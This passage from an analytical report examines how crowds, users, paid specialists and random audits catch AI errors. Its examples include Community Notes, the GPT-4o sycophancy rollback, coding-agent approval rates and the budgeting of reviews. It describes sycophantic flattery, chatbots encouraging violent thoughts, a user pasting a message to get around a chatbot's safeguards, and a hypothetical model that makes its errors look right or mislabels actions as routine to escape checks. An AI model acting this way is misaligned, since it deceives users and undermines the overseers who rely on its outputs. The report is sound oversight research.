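Both samples consist of claims that professionals thought worth debunking, and contributors may well have corrected others that the professionals ignored. Still, the crowd resembles a very cautious reviewer whose flags are nearly always right but who misses most errors. The bridging rule helps explain both results. People from opposing political camps are unlikely to agree about a false claim that one camp wants to believe.

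### What the delay costs

Notes also arrive late. Arora, Aouidef and Goel (2026), in *Community Notes Across Platforms*, cite research by Chuai and others in which the median note appeared 18.1 hours after the post. On average, half of a post's reposts happen within 6.25 hours. For health posts, *Beyond the Crowd* found a median of 10.4 hours before anyone writes a note and another 7.2 before the ratings produce a verdict. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) found a median of 6.2 hours from writing to display, but a mean of 21.7 because some notes take far longer.

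Studies that Laprevotte cites found that a note reduces reposts by 45% to 62% once it appears, but they also suggest that about 80% of the engagement with a post has already happened by then. If a note cuts the remaining 20% by about half, it prevents roughly a tenth of the post's total spread. If only one false post in five gets a note, the programme would reduce the spread of all false posts by about 2%.

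That estimate is rough because notes may go to the posts that spread furthest, and because they make authors more likely to delete a misleading post. But it fits the review *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), which concludes that delay limits the overall effect of notes, even though they reduce engagement once they appear.

Some of the delay comes from the display rule, and X could shorten it without finding more volunteers. Laprevotte tested a rule that publishes a note once its ratings are at least as strong, on eight measures, as those of five notes X had already displayed. On past data, this rule would have added 35,945 notes, and randomly selected raters found them about as helpful as the notes that only X's system displayed. Notes that both systems published would have appeared earlier by a median of less than an hour. The rule also made it easier for a few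 coordinated accounts to get a note published.

### Meta's version

Meta ended its partnership with professional fact-checkers in the United States in 2025 and introduced notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, using X's published algorithm. *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* (Mündges, 2026) reports that the programme had 1.4 million contributors by September 2026 but had produced only about 50,000 notes. According to Laprevotte, about 6% of proposed notes reach the public.

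Mantzarlis found notes on 3.0% of the Instagram posts that AFP had debunked, compared with 20.5% on X. Meta replied that its programme is newer and now labels twice as many posts a day as the fact-checkers did. Both figures can be right, because the volunteers and the fact-checkers correct different things. *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks* (Mantzarlis, 2026) draws on 6,519 notes from the month before the midterms. About a quarter concerned US politics, and many offered opinions or unnecessary context instead of checking a fact. But some corrected politicians, whose posts Meta's professional partners had not been allowed to flag.

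A platform can therefore report a growing number of notes while the most harmful claims go uncorrected. Outsiders can't yet properly check whether this is happening at Meta, because it publishes only a daily selection of about 40 notes and little information about the ones it doesn't display.

### When an AI writes the notes

Since September 2025, X has let AI systems propose notes. Human contributors rate these notes in the usual way, so part of the crowd's work is now reviewing AI outputs.

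Miller and colleagues report that in June 2026, X's own AI writer produced 41% of proposed Community Notes and 52% of those displayed. Renée DiResta, a researcher who built her own note-writing bot, points out in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026) that X runs all six of the AI writers that dominate the programme. The number of notes displayed each day rose by 86% in the year after AI writers arrived. Of the posts with a displayed note, 42% had notes only from AI and 30% had notes only from people, so AI and people partly cover different posts.

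Raters seem to like AI-written notes. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* reports that X displayed 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human notes from September 2025 to March 2026. Among notes that got a verdict, X displayed 88.8% of the AI notes and 68.5% of the human ones. These figures imply that only about 20% of AI notes and 13% of human notes got a verdict.

The AI might have chosen easier posts. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) accounts for this by comparing AI and human notes on the same posts. Over three months, the researchers' AI system wrote 1,614 notes on posts that also received 1,332 human notes. X displayed 13% of the AI notes and 18% of the human notes, but the AI could write a note only after enough users had flagged the post, so its notes usually came later and received fewer ratings. Among people who had rated every note on a post, the AI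 notes scored slightly higher, at 0.21 compared with 0.18. People of every political leaning rated the AI notes higher on average, with the smallest difference among those on the right.

These results measure raters' approval. None of the researchers planted false AI notes to see whether raters would reject them, so we don't know how often the crowd catches AI errors. Approval may also become a weaker sign of accuracy over time, because X has trained its note-writing model on what earlier raters found helpful. Such a model could learn to sound neutral and well sourced more easily than it learns to be right. Raters who check a note with Grok, X's chatbot, may be using a model closely related to the one that wrote it.

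Human raters have also become the scarce resource. X's automated note writer skips posts unlikely to earn a displayed note and deletes notes after a few poor ratings, so it used only 22% of all ratings in June. This saves raters effort, but it means that software increasingly determines what they judge.

### How much the crowd borrows from specialists

Volunteers who correct claims about vaccines have rarely run a trial themselves, so they link to someone who knows the subject, sometimes a professional fact-checker. Miller and colleagues describe a study by Borenstein and others in which notes on claims with a documented history were twice as likely to cite fact-checkers. They also cite Zhao and Naaman, who found that community notes are faster than professional fact-checks but tend to build on them for common topics. This reliance may vary by language, since fact-checkers cover some languages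 better than others. *Community Notes* (2025) examined the question using 671,358 notes from around the world.

Counting links to fact-checkers probably understates how much the crowd relies on specialists. A note that cites a court record, a health agency or a newspaper's reporting also depends on paid expert work. These sources also help notes succeed, as *References to unbiased sources increase the helpfulness of community fact-checks* found. Li and Bakker's AI clearly outperformed human writers on health and conspiracy theories, where authoritative sources exist, but had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content. X's AI writer can decline to write a note if it can't find adequate sources.

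So the crowd mainly helps by finding posts that need correcting, linking them to existing evidence and showing that people on both sides accept the result. If platforms treat volunteers as a replacement for fact-checkers and the fact-checkers lose their funding, the notes could get worse too. EFCSN (2026), a European network of fact-checking organisations, says that Meta's Oversight Board has urged the company to keep working with professionals, especially before elections and during conflicts. EFCSN's members would benefit from that advice, but the evidence on sources supports it.

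### Whether enough users would catch an AI's mistake

An AI system's users may not catch enough of its errors even if there are millions of them, though people sometimes assume they will. Crowds have checked claims well when many people could see the same public claim, someone had already published evidence about it, a good number of people rated it, and a sensible rule combined their ratings. Even under these conditions, X's contributors put notes on only about a fifth of the posts that AFP had debunked.

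A private chatbot answer has only one reader, so it lacks most of these conditions. Under X's main rule, a note's only rating would have to exceed the predicted rating by 3.99, on a scale that stops at 1. X could lower this threshold, but then one person's opinion would determine the result. If an answer is slanted to suit the user's politics, the people who would object to it never see it.

Published evidence is available for some AI answers, such as the date a law takes effect. But if an AI summarises someone's lease, the lease is the only source, and a crowd can't check the summary unless the tenant shares the lease.

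A developer could hire the missing raters. Ten ratings of a headline cost Allen and colleagues about 90 cents, so rating a million AI answers would cost about $900,000 at the same rate. But reading a long answer takes more than the 36 seconds spent on a headline, and users would have to agree to let strangers read their conversations. Paid crowds are therefore more practical for checking samples of answers to general questions than for checking everything a chatbot writes.

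A chatbot's developer may also be able to pool the evidence when the AI repeats one false claim to many people in different words. Arora and colleagues tried something similar with public posts. They took 340 claims that had received notes on X and found 140 of them on another network, Bluesky. Their software for matching notes to new posts was right about 73% of the time and found about 70% of the known matches. A developer could similarly compare a chatbot's answers with corrected public claims, though more than a quarter of the matches would be wrong at that accuracy. This would help with rumours already circulating, but not with a wrong dose in one patient's summary.

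## What users catch and miss in the AI systems they use

Developers depend mostly on users to catch mistakes in private answers. Users can rate an answer, which takes a second. They can also report problems or look for them, which takes minutes or hours. If the system is an agent, they can refuse it permission to act. Users do much better at some of these tasks than at others.

### Ratings and the GPT-4o update

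On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users at the expense of honesty. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, which score the models' answers. For this update, it added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

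The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers, experienced staff who spend a lot of time talking to each new model, said the model felt slightly off. But they were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. None of the tests OpenAI required before release measured sycophancy either. OpenAI weighed the good results against the testers' vague unease and released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

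By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong with the model. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday. OpenAI had watched user feedback, among other signals, over the weekend, so users probably helped to expose the fault, though their own ratings had also encouraged it.

The same users could catch some errors and miss others because a thumbs-down flags only errors that annoy them. Suppose users give a thumbs-down to 2% of sound answers but only 1% of wrong answers that flatter them. Among 10,000 answers of each kind, the developer would count about 200 complaints about the sound answers and 100 about the flattering ones. The hit rate is lower than the false alarm rate, so the ratings are worse than guesses. Collecting more ratings would only make the developer more confident in the wrong conclusion that the flattering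 answers are better.

The episode is weaker evidence for the expert testers than it may seem, because they noticed that something was off but did not identify what it was. OpenAI also hasn't published how often its testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine, so outsiders can't calculate their false alarm rate.

OpenAI said in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help when users can see the consequences of bad advice, but not when they never find out. In its later account, OpenAI added tests for sycophancy and a trial phase for users who choose to give direct feedback. It also committed to blocking a release over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even if the user trial goes well.

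### Specialists as paid raters

Developers also pay people to rate and label material for training, and at least one has replaced generalists with specialists. In September 2025, xAI dismissed at least 500 members of the team that prepares data for its chatbot, Grok. Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees* (2025) quotes the company telling staff that it no longer needed most generalist "AI tutors". xAI planned to increase its specialist team tenfold, in fields such as medicine and finance.

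By March 2026, xAI was advertising for bankers, portfolio managers, traders and credit analysts (Bloomberg, *Musk’s xAI Hiring Credit Experts, Bankers to Teach Grok Finance*, 2026). In June it paused the hiring of professionals, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Pauses Hiring for Specialists to Train Grok Chatbot* (2026), which adds that rival companies typically rely on contractors from outside firms. xAI's team still included hundreds of experts a few days after the pause.

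None of these reports gives evidence that Grok's answers improved as a result. xAI said its specialists were "adding huge value", but it was hiring more of them at the time. Even if Grok got better at finance, the cause could have been a larger model or better software. A fair test would be to train two copies of the same model, one on specialists' ratings and one on generalists', and have other experts compare the answers without knowing which copy produced them.

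Specialist review still seems likely to help somewhat, since a generalist can't tell whether an answer about leveraged loans is right. But a banker who rates a sample answer about pensions knows nothing about the person who will later ask for advice.

### Faults that users reported before developers found them

A written complaint tells a developer much more than a thumbs-down. In early 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained that it had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes that the company had made in March and April:

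- It had lowered the default amount of reasoning to make the agent faster. Its own tests had found only a slight loss of quality, but users said they would rather wait.
- A bug made the agent discard its earlier reasoning at every turn once a session had been idle for an hour, which made it forgetful and repetitive.
- A new instruction to write less had reduced the quality of its code. The original tests missed this, but a broader set later showed a 3% drop on one measure.

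The bug had got past several human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated changes, one of them only on the company's internal version, had made it hard to reproduce. The complaints looked at first like the usual variation in feedback, because each change affected different users at different times. Anthropic says users made the fixes possible by sending reports or posting examples that it could reproduce.

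OpenAI investigated similar complaints about its coding agent, Codex, in October 2025. Tibo (2025), in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, describes how the team improved its feedback command so that engineers could trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware that had run it. The team was soon sorting through more than 100 issues a day. It found no single large fault that would explain a steady decline, but it confirmed several small ones, including slightly worse performance on some older hardware and a bug that sometimes made the agent switch languages mid-sentence.

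Users had also complained that tasks were taking longer. The team measured response times and found that they had improved overall, but in some of the reported sessions the agent had kept retrying a task with longer and longer time limits. Users can therefore accurately report what happened to them but be wrong about whether it is happening more often, or why.

Neither company has published the share of reports that proved correct. Both decided that more of their staff should use the public version, which suggests that users had found some faults simply because the developers were using a different one.

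### Groups of users as auditors

In a user-led audit, people who are not professional auditors deliberately test a system for harmful behaviour and report what they find. They often draw on experience that the developer's staff lack. *WeAudit* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Mack and others in which people with disabilities reviewed AI-generated images and found that the images tended to show disabled people as sad, lonely and inactive wheelchair users. Professional auditors often miss biases of this kind.

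Deng and colleagues built a tool for such audits that could show the results of two prompts side by side. They had 45 students spend 40 minutes using it to look for harmful biases in the image generator Stable Diffusion. One participant, who came from Pakistan, saw nothing wrong with the images for "Pakistani people" until they compared them with the images for "Indian people", which were of much better quality. The students submitted 164 reports, 74% of which relied on comparing prompts. The tool encouraged comparisons, so the share might be lower without it. Still, someone who requested only one set of images could not have made these comparisons.

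To check the reports, the researchers asked 84 crowdworkers whether they could understand why the reporter found the images harmful. On average, 80% said they could. This is a lenient test, because a person can understand a complaint without confirming it. A pattern in a handful of images can arise by chance, and confirming it would require generating many more.

The check also rejected some reports that may have been right. In a few cases, every member of the research team understood the harm but most of the crowdworkers did not. The researchers suspect that the users who reported these harms belonged to minority groups with few members among the crowdworkers. A majority vote could therefore throw out the reports that a developer most needs from users. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026), a study of auditing tools for educators in Hawaii, warns that recruiting auditors from crowdwork platforms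 may not give developers the most productive results.

Adding more users may not widen an audit much either. Race and gender made up 69% of the students' labels for affected groups, and no report combined education with disability, for example. The ten industry practitioners who reviewed the results still found them useful, particularly the explanations of who might be harmed and why.

In a public contest in 2023, people tried to make chatbots misbehave, and judges decided whether they had succeeded. *Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data* lists 2,244 participants and 6,384 submissions, of which the judges accepted 2,702. That is 42%, although the organisers' slide gives 45%. ITPro Today reports that 76% of submissions on faulty maths succeeded, compared with 61% on false geography and 45% on false legal information. The chatbots are out of date, and the contestants were trying to cause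 errors, so these figures don't show how often users' everyday complaints are right. But more than half of the submissions failed even though the contestants were looking for faults, so a developer still needs people to check what users send in.

### Approving an agent's actions

Coding agents can delete files, publish private data or change a live system. By default, many ask the user to approve each risky step. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* to find out how people supervise such agents. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

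The developers did most of their supervision before and after the agent worked. They wrote standing instructions, listed actions the agent must never take, agreed on a plan with it, and reviewed the finished code. They rarely watched it work, and most never made a point of reading its reasoning while it ran.

Developers took shortcuts even in the final review. They treated the agreed plan as a reliable account of what the agent had done, although agents can depart from a plan. They took passing tests as proof that the code was right, although an agent that has misunderstood the task may write tests that repeat the misunderstanding. They skimmed summaries and trusted the agent more on subjects they didn't know. The interviews can't show how many errors developers missed because of these habits.

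Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission but reject 39% of its plans. The high approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests if only one command in 1,000 were dangerous. The comparison with plans is more telling. People know what they want built, so they can judge a plan, but many can't easily tell what a particular command will do.

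Anthropic also commissioned an experiment in which 1,053 paid professional testers worked with the agent in a practice environment. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not what the test was about. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command, which would never run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic gave the same commands to its "auto mode", in which a separate AI model reviews each action and blocks the risky ones. The table below comes from the published totals.

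| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |

Auto mode alone caught 89.0% of the dangerous commands. If the testers had also reviewed every command, that would have risen only to 89.6%. They would have added little because they refused just 5% of the dangerous commands that auto mode allowed, compared with 15% of those it blocked.

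The testers also got worse during a session, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's engineers call this "approval fatigue", meaning that people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

The company was promoting its own product, and the experiment probably understates how careful people are with their own work, because testers in a practice environment had no files to lose. The article also gives no false alarm rate for auto mode in this test, so it doesn't show how much harmless work auto mode would have blocked. Even so, a hit rate of 13.6% on obviously dangerous commands is low.

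Many users had already stopped reviewing each step. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission requests. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans, but it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Whether agents wear down the people who oversee them

Approval fatigue sets in within hours. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that agents also do slower, more lasting damage. The argument builds on a problem the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more an automated system does by itself, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is when the system fails.

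The argument is that agents produce more plans, reasoning and actions than anyone can follow, so users begin to approve them by habit. Because the agent does the work, users also lose the skills they need to judge it, and beginners may never acquire them. If developers then treat users' approvals as a sign of success and train on them, models will learn to produce work that is easy to approve, with confident summaries and simplified plans, and users will examine it even less.

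Anthropic's experiment supports the first step, but the evidence for a lasting loss of skill is weaker. Mitchell and colleagues rely on research on other kinds of automation, developers' accounts of their own experience, and an early study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. None of this measures whether people who use agents for a year get worse at catching the agents' errors. Nobody has shown the full feedback loop with approvals either, but the GPT-4o update shows that something similar can happen with ratings.

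Mitchell and colleagues also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that agents take actions rather than return documents for the user to judge, and that agents are changing too fast for people to keep up. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* offers some evidence of adaptation, however. It reports that experienced users approve fewer steps individually but interrupt the agent more often when something looks unusual, so they may have learned where to look. But it isn't clear how many of their interruptions catch real errors, and people who supervise agents badly may have stopped using them before becoming experienced.

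Another objection is that better explanations and records will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these would help, but say that a tired person may not read an explanation and that a wrong explanation can mislead. The last objection is that better-aligned AI will need less oversight. They reply that nobody has yet shown that oversight will become unnecessary, and that training on human preferences can't fix the problem if people prefer answers that make them less careful. This reply is strongest for models trained on approvals and ratings, and weaker where a developer can test an agent's work against known right answers.

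Many of the proposed remedies suit employers better than private users. An employer can schedule breaks, plant errors to see whether staff catch them, and have people regularly do the work without AI. It can also ensure that whoever approves an output doesn't benefit from it, which an ordinary user can't do.

### When the user is also an expert

A journalist or programmer who uses AI at work seems to have the advantages of both specialist reviewers and ordinary users, because they know the subject and what they asked for. How much this helps depends on whether they did the underlying work themselves.

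At the Norwegian newspaper *Bergens Tidende*, AI writes short versions of finished stories, which the reporter and then an editor must check. *I have a front-row seat to Norway’s cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment* (Trattner, 2026) quotes the paper's development editor, who estimates that a reporter takes between a few seconds and two minutes to check a summary and three to five minutes to write one. About one summary in ten needs a correction, usually because the grammar is clumsy or the main point is missing. These figures are estimates, and the newspaper helps to fund Trattner's research centre, but they are plausible because the reporter has just written the story and knows what the summary should contain. The reporter is less likely to notice a mistake that was in the original story.

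By contrast, a programmer who has an agent write new code may not understand it well. One of the developers that Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed said that their understanding of such code was "very surface level" because they hadn't written it. Another had released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding that the code "looked legit". Although this developer was an experienced programmer, their ability to check that feature was closer to an ordinary user's than to a specialist's.

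Experts also choose when to check carefully. One developer approved every line of serious software because colleagues relied on them to know exactly what it did. Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes, which is sensible unless the prototype later becomes the product.

### When the user likes the wrong answer

When a chatbot agrees with a user's false belief, the user may be the person least likely to report it. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied extreme cases in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*. They collected the chat logs of 19 people who had suffered psychological harm, by their own or their families' account. Many of the participants came to the study through a support group. The researchers read samples themselves and used an AI model to label all 391,562 messages. The model's labels agreed with the researchers' labels almost as well as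 the researchers agreed with one another.

More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and 21% misrepresented the chatbot as sentient. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbots encouraged them in a third of cases. One user worked against the chatbot's safeguards by repeatedly pasting in a message designed to preserve its personality.

These cases are not typical, and the researchers left out logs that showed no signs of delusion. Without a comparison group, the study can't show whether ordinary conversations contain less flattery, or how often chatbots cause delusions. But it shows that people can continue a harmful conversation for thousands of messages. Reports came only after the user or a relative had recognised the harm, which is too late for a system that relies on users to report harm.

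Milder cases may be much more common. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on real conversations with Claude in which users gave good ratings to exchanges that had left their beliefs or actions less in line with reality. Outside auditors may miss these cases too, because a test with a new account and a single prompt doesn't reproduce months of conversation with a chatbot that remembers the user. *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (2026) argues that existing audits can miss harms that arise from the way people use personalised tools.

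### Which errors users can see

Users mostly catch errors that they know enough to recognise and that would bother them.

Users are good at noticing errors they can see for themselves, such as a plan for the wrong product, a summary that leaves out the main point of their own article, or an answer that changes language halfway through. But they notice these errors only if they read the output. In InfoQ (2026), a Claude Code user points out that drops in quality are obvious when a person works with the agent directly, but in an automated process they may not show until three tasks later.

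Some errors are visible only to a specialist. A harmful command, a misused programming library or a wrong rule about credit can look normal to the person who asked for help. When one does, the user's silence is not evidence that the answer was right.

Some errors are visible only across many cases. The Codex bug that switched languages affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Someone with 100 sessions would have at most about a 22% chance of seeing it, and would probably dismiss it as a fluke, but it could occur up to 2,500 times in a million sessions. Unfair treatment can be even harder to spot, because each answer may look acceptable until someone compares it with what other people receive. Users can supply the cases, but the developer or an auditor has to combine them.

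When an AI output harms someone other than the user, the user may be satisfied with it or may even have asked for the harm. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) mentions the worldwide uproar over people using Grok to digitally undress others. The people who made those images got what they wanted, while the people in them may not have used Grok or known that the images existed. A feedback button inside the chatbot doesn't help them, so a developer needs a way for outsiders to complain and its own checks for harm that nobody has reported.

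## Dividing review work when an AI may hide its errors

Specialists can check only a small share of what a busy AI system produces, so the developer has to choose whether to send them outputs that users report or outputs picked at random. The better choice depends on whether wrong outputs look wrong to users.

### Reports compared with random audits

Suppose an AI system produces a million outputs a day, of which 1,000 (0.1%) are wrong. The numbers in this example are made up. Assume for now that nothing about the system tends to make its mistakes look right. Users report 2.5% of the wrong outputs (25) and 0.5% of the correct ones (4,995), so the developer receives 5,020 reports a day. Its specialists can check 5,020 outputs a day, and they catch 90% of the wrong outputs they check.

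If the specialists check the reports, they see 25 wrong outputs and catch about 22. If they instead check 5,020 outputs chosen at random, they see about five wrong ones and catch four or five. Checking reports catches about five times as many errors here, even though 99.5% of the reports are groundless.

To see when reports do better in general, let *b* be the base rate, *w* the share of wrong outputs that users report and *c* the share of correct outputs that they report. The share of reports that concern a wrong output is

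*bw* / (*bw* + (1 − *b*)*c*).

In a random audit, the share of wrong outputs is simply *b*. Reports are better if the first figure is larger than *b*, which means that *w* > *bw* + (1 − *b*)*c*. Subtracting *bw* from both sides leaves (1 − *b*)*w* > (1 − *b*)*c*, or

*w* > *c*.

So user reports are better than random selection at directing specialists to errors whenever users report a larger share of wrong outputs than of correct ones. This holds whatever the base rate and the specialists' hit rate, provided the hit rate is the same for both kinds of case. Reports can therefore be a good guide to where specialists should look even when users miss 97.5% of errors, as they do here.

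A random audit is still worth some of the budget, because it shows how many errors users aren't reporting. If the specialists spent 1,000 of their daily checks on random outputs, they would catch about 27 errors in 30 days. Allowing for the 10% they miss, that implies about 30,000 errors in the month's 30 million outputs, give or take a fifth. Checks on user reports would imply about 750 errors among the reported outputs. The developer could then estimate that users report one error in 40, which it could not learn from the reports alone. In exchange, the specialists would catch between three and four fewer errors each day.

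### When wrong outputs look right

Suppose the system's wrong outputs look better than its correct ones. Training on people's ratings can cause this without any intent to deceive, much as it helped make GPT-4o more flattering. More worryingly, a model might pursue an aim its developer didn't choose and conceal the evidence. The arithmetic is the same whether or not the model intends to deceive.

If users reported only 0.1% of wrong outputs but still reported 0.5% of correct ones, their reports would contain one wrong output instead of 25. The table shows how many errors the specialists would catch each day, assuming their hit rate stays at 90%.

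| What the specialists check | Honest errors | Errors that look right |
|---|---|---|
| User reports | 22.5 | 0.9 |
| Random outputs | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Half of each | 13.5 | 2.7 |

Outputs that users report are now less likely to contain errors than outputs they don't report, and collecting more reports would not help. The developer might not notice the change, because the number of reports would fall only from 5,020 to 4,996. An organisation that judges quality mainly by complaints would conclude that nothing had changed.

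If an AI hides its errors, a random audit still selects as many outputs with errors as before, because selection doesn't depend on how an output looks. But specialists may well be less likely to recognise those errors. If the share they recognise fell from 90% to 30%, the audit would catch about 1.5 errors a day. Specialists who audit a system that may hide its errors therefore need evidence from outside the output, such as the source document or a record of what an agent actually changed.

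Developers can also choose cases by signals that don't depend on users, such as the model's own confidence, but confidence can be unstable. Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, had GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions put to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics, using eight versions of the instructions and settings. The versions were about equally accurate, matching human coders' labels between 68.2% and 70.3% of the time. But a rule that sent any answer with a confidence score below 0.99 to a human reviewer would have referred between 0.9% and 41.0% of answers, depending on the version. With a million outputs a day, that would be 9,000 to 410,000 referrals, and the specialists in the example can handle 5,020.

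Disagreement between versions was a more useful signal in the same experiment. The eight versions gave differing labels on 24.3% of the questions. Based on Yorke's totals, the main version was wrong on about 60% of these disputed questions and 21% of the others, assuming the human labels are correct. But all eight versions gave the same wrong label on 191 questions, which made up about half of the main version's errors. If the developer sent only disputed cases to people, nobody would check that half. AI judges from different companies also share many errors, so adding other models would solve only part of the problem. People should also check some outputs that no signal has flagged.

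### What a random audit can miss

An audit of 5,020 outputs in a million covers about 0.5% of them. With a 90% hit rate, the chance of catching any particular wrong output is 0.00502 × 0.9, or about 0.0045. If the system produces *k* bad outputs of the same kind, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.0045)ᵏ.

The chance that specialists catch at least one bad output is about 0.5% if there is only one, 36% if there are 100, and 90% if there are 500. They would first catch a recurring fault after about 220 cases on average. That may be acceptable for a wrong museum opening time, but not for a payment to the wrong account. The formula also assumes that each case gives the specialists a fresh chance to notice the fault. If they don't know that a certain kind of output is wrong, they will pass all 500.

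The developer can improve the odds of catching a fault by auditing some outputs more heavily than others. Suppose 10,000 of the million outputs move money, and specialists check 2,000 of those. If a fault causes ten wrong payments, the specialists have an 86% chance of catching at least one, compared with 4% if the audit is spread evenly over all outputs. This works only if the developer sorts outputs by what they do, because an AI that misleadingly describes an action as routine could otherwise move it into the group that specialists rarely check.

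Even a perfect audit comes too late for an irreversible act, such as sending a confidential file to a stranger, so a person or a program has to check such acts before they happen. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses reversible and irreversible threats separately, and it distinguishes monitoring after the fact from measures that block an action.

Checking outputs in advance quickly uses up specialists' time. If 2,000 of the million daily outputs were irreversible acts, checking them all would take 40% of that time. Making fewer acts irreversible would reduce this work. A bank can hold a transfer for an hour, and a company can keep deleted files for a month, so that errors found later can still be reversed.

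Most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a dangerous command, so users shouldn't check commands alone. A specialist or a program could work out what a command will do, and the software could then ask the user in plain words whether they want that.

### Where to place specialist checks

Much AI work takes several steps, and an early mistake can affect all the later ones. A reviewer who reads only the final document may find it consistent and well argued, even though it answers the wrong question.

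*Where Must the Human Remain in the Loop?*, a November 2026 conference abstract by Dhaundiyal, Prasad and colleagues, compared different points at which experts could review an AI system's work. It studied health technology assessment, in which experts gather evidence to help health systems decide whether a treatment is worth paying for. The AI system did parts of this work, such as framing the question, extracting evidence and choosing which treatments to compare, for ten cancer-treatment scenarios. Experts judged 100 of its intermediate outputs and found 40 errors, which they classed as 14 material, 21 moderate and 5 minor. The researchers then worked out which errors would remain under four review arrangements.

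| When experts review | Errors that survive | Material errors that survive |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 40 | 14 |
| At the end | 24 | 1 |
| At the midpoint | 14 | 0 |
| At each critical stage | 0 | 0 |

Final review removed 13 of the 14 material errors but only 3 of the other 26. Midpoint review, done after the AI had extracted the evidence and chosen the comparisons, removed all the material errors and 12 of the others.

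Dhaundiyal and colleagues decided in advance which checkpoint could reasonably identify each type of error, and counted an error as caught if the arrangement included that checkpoint. Staged review's perfect score therefore assumes that reviewers catch every error they could reasonably identify. But experts who checked an AI's scores for teaching videos caught 44% of the planted errors. At that rate, staged review would still do better than final review, though it would leave about 22 of the 40 errors, compared with about 33. Dhaundiyal and colleagues' study is also small, and all its authors work for one company, Evalueserve.

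The researchers also did not measure how much expert time each arrangement would take, which matters because staged review needs more checks per case. The extra checks may be worthwhile for a report that affects thousands of patients, but no one could review a million chatbot answers this way. The abstract's figures suggest that, when the budget is limited, an expert's time could be better spent on an early check, before later work depends on the result, than on a careful reading at the end. For an AI agent, the early check would usually cover its plan, which users also seem to judge better than single commands. Someone still has to check that the agent followed the plan.

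A developer can also require a check before moving to the next stage of its own work. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and receives scores. The aim is a safety case, an organised argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, as used in safety-critical industries such as aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI treats this as a goal to work towards and accepts that it will be hard to make AI safety cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

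### The cost of specialist time

In the example with a million outputs, 5,020 checks at five minutes each take about 418 hours, or a full day's work for 52 people. Catching one error takes about 19 hours of work if reviewers check user reports about honest errors, and about 93 hours in a random audit. At an assumed $60 an hour, that is roughly $1,100 and $5,600 per error caught.

However, the price per error is a poor way to compare user reports with audits, because the errors may differ in importance. A user might report a clumsy sentence that annoyed them, while an audit might reveal a fault that affects thousands of people without their knowledge. $5,600 may be a low price for finding an error if it allows the developer to fix the cause.

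Thorough checks also take longer, so reviewers can do fewer of them. At 26 minutes each, the pace of facial examiners on the European test, the same 52 people could check 965 outputs a day instead of 5,020. The slower pace would be worthwhile if it raised their hit rate more than fivefold. That is impossible for honest errors, where the hit rate is already 90%, but possible for well-hidden ones, which a quick reading might hardly ever catch. A sensible arrangement might therefore be to give most reports a quick check and a small random sample a slow one.

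### Who reviews, who sees alarms and who can stop the system

AI control means safety measures that are meant to work even if the AI is working against its overseers. Alignment, by contrast, aims to make the AI act as its developers intend. People can use control measures without believing that a particular model is hostile, just as a bank can require a second signature on large payments without assuming that its staff are thieves.

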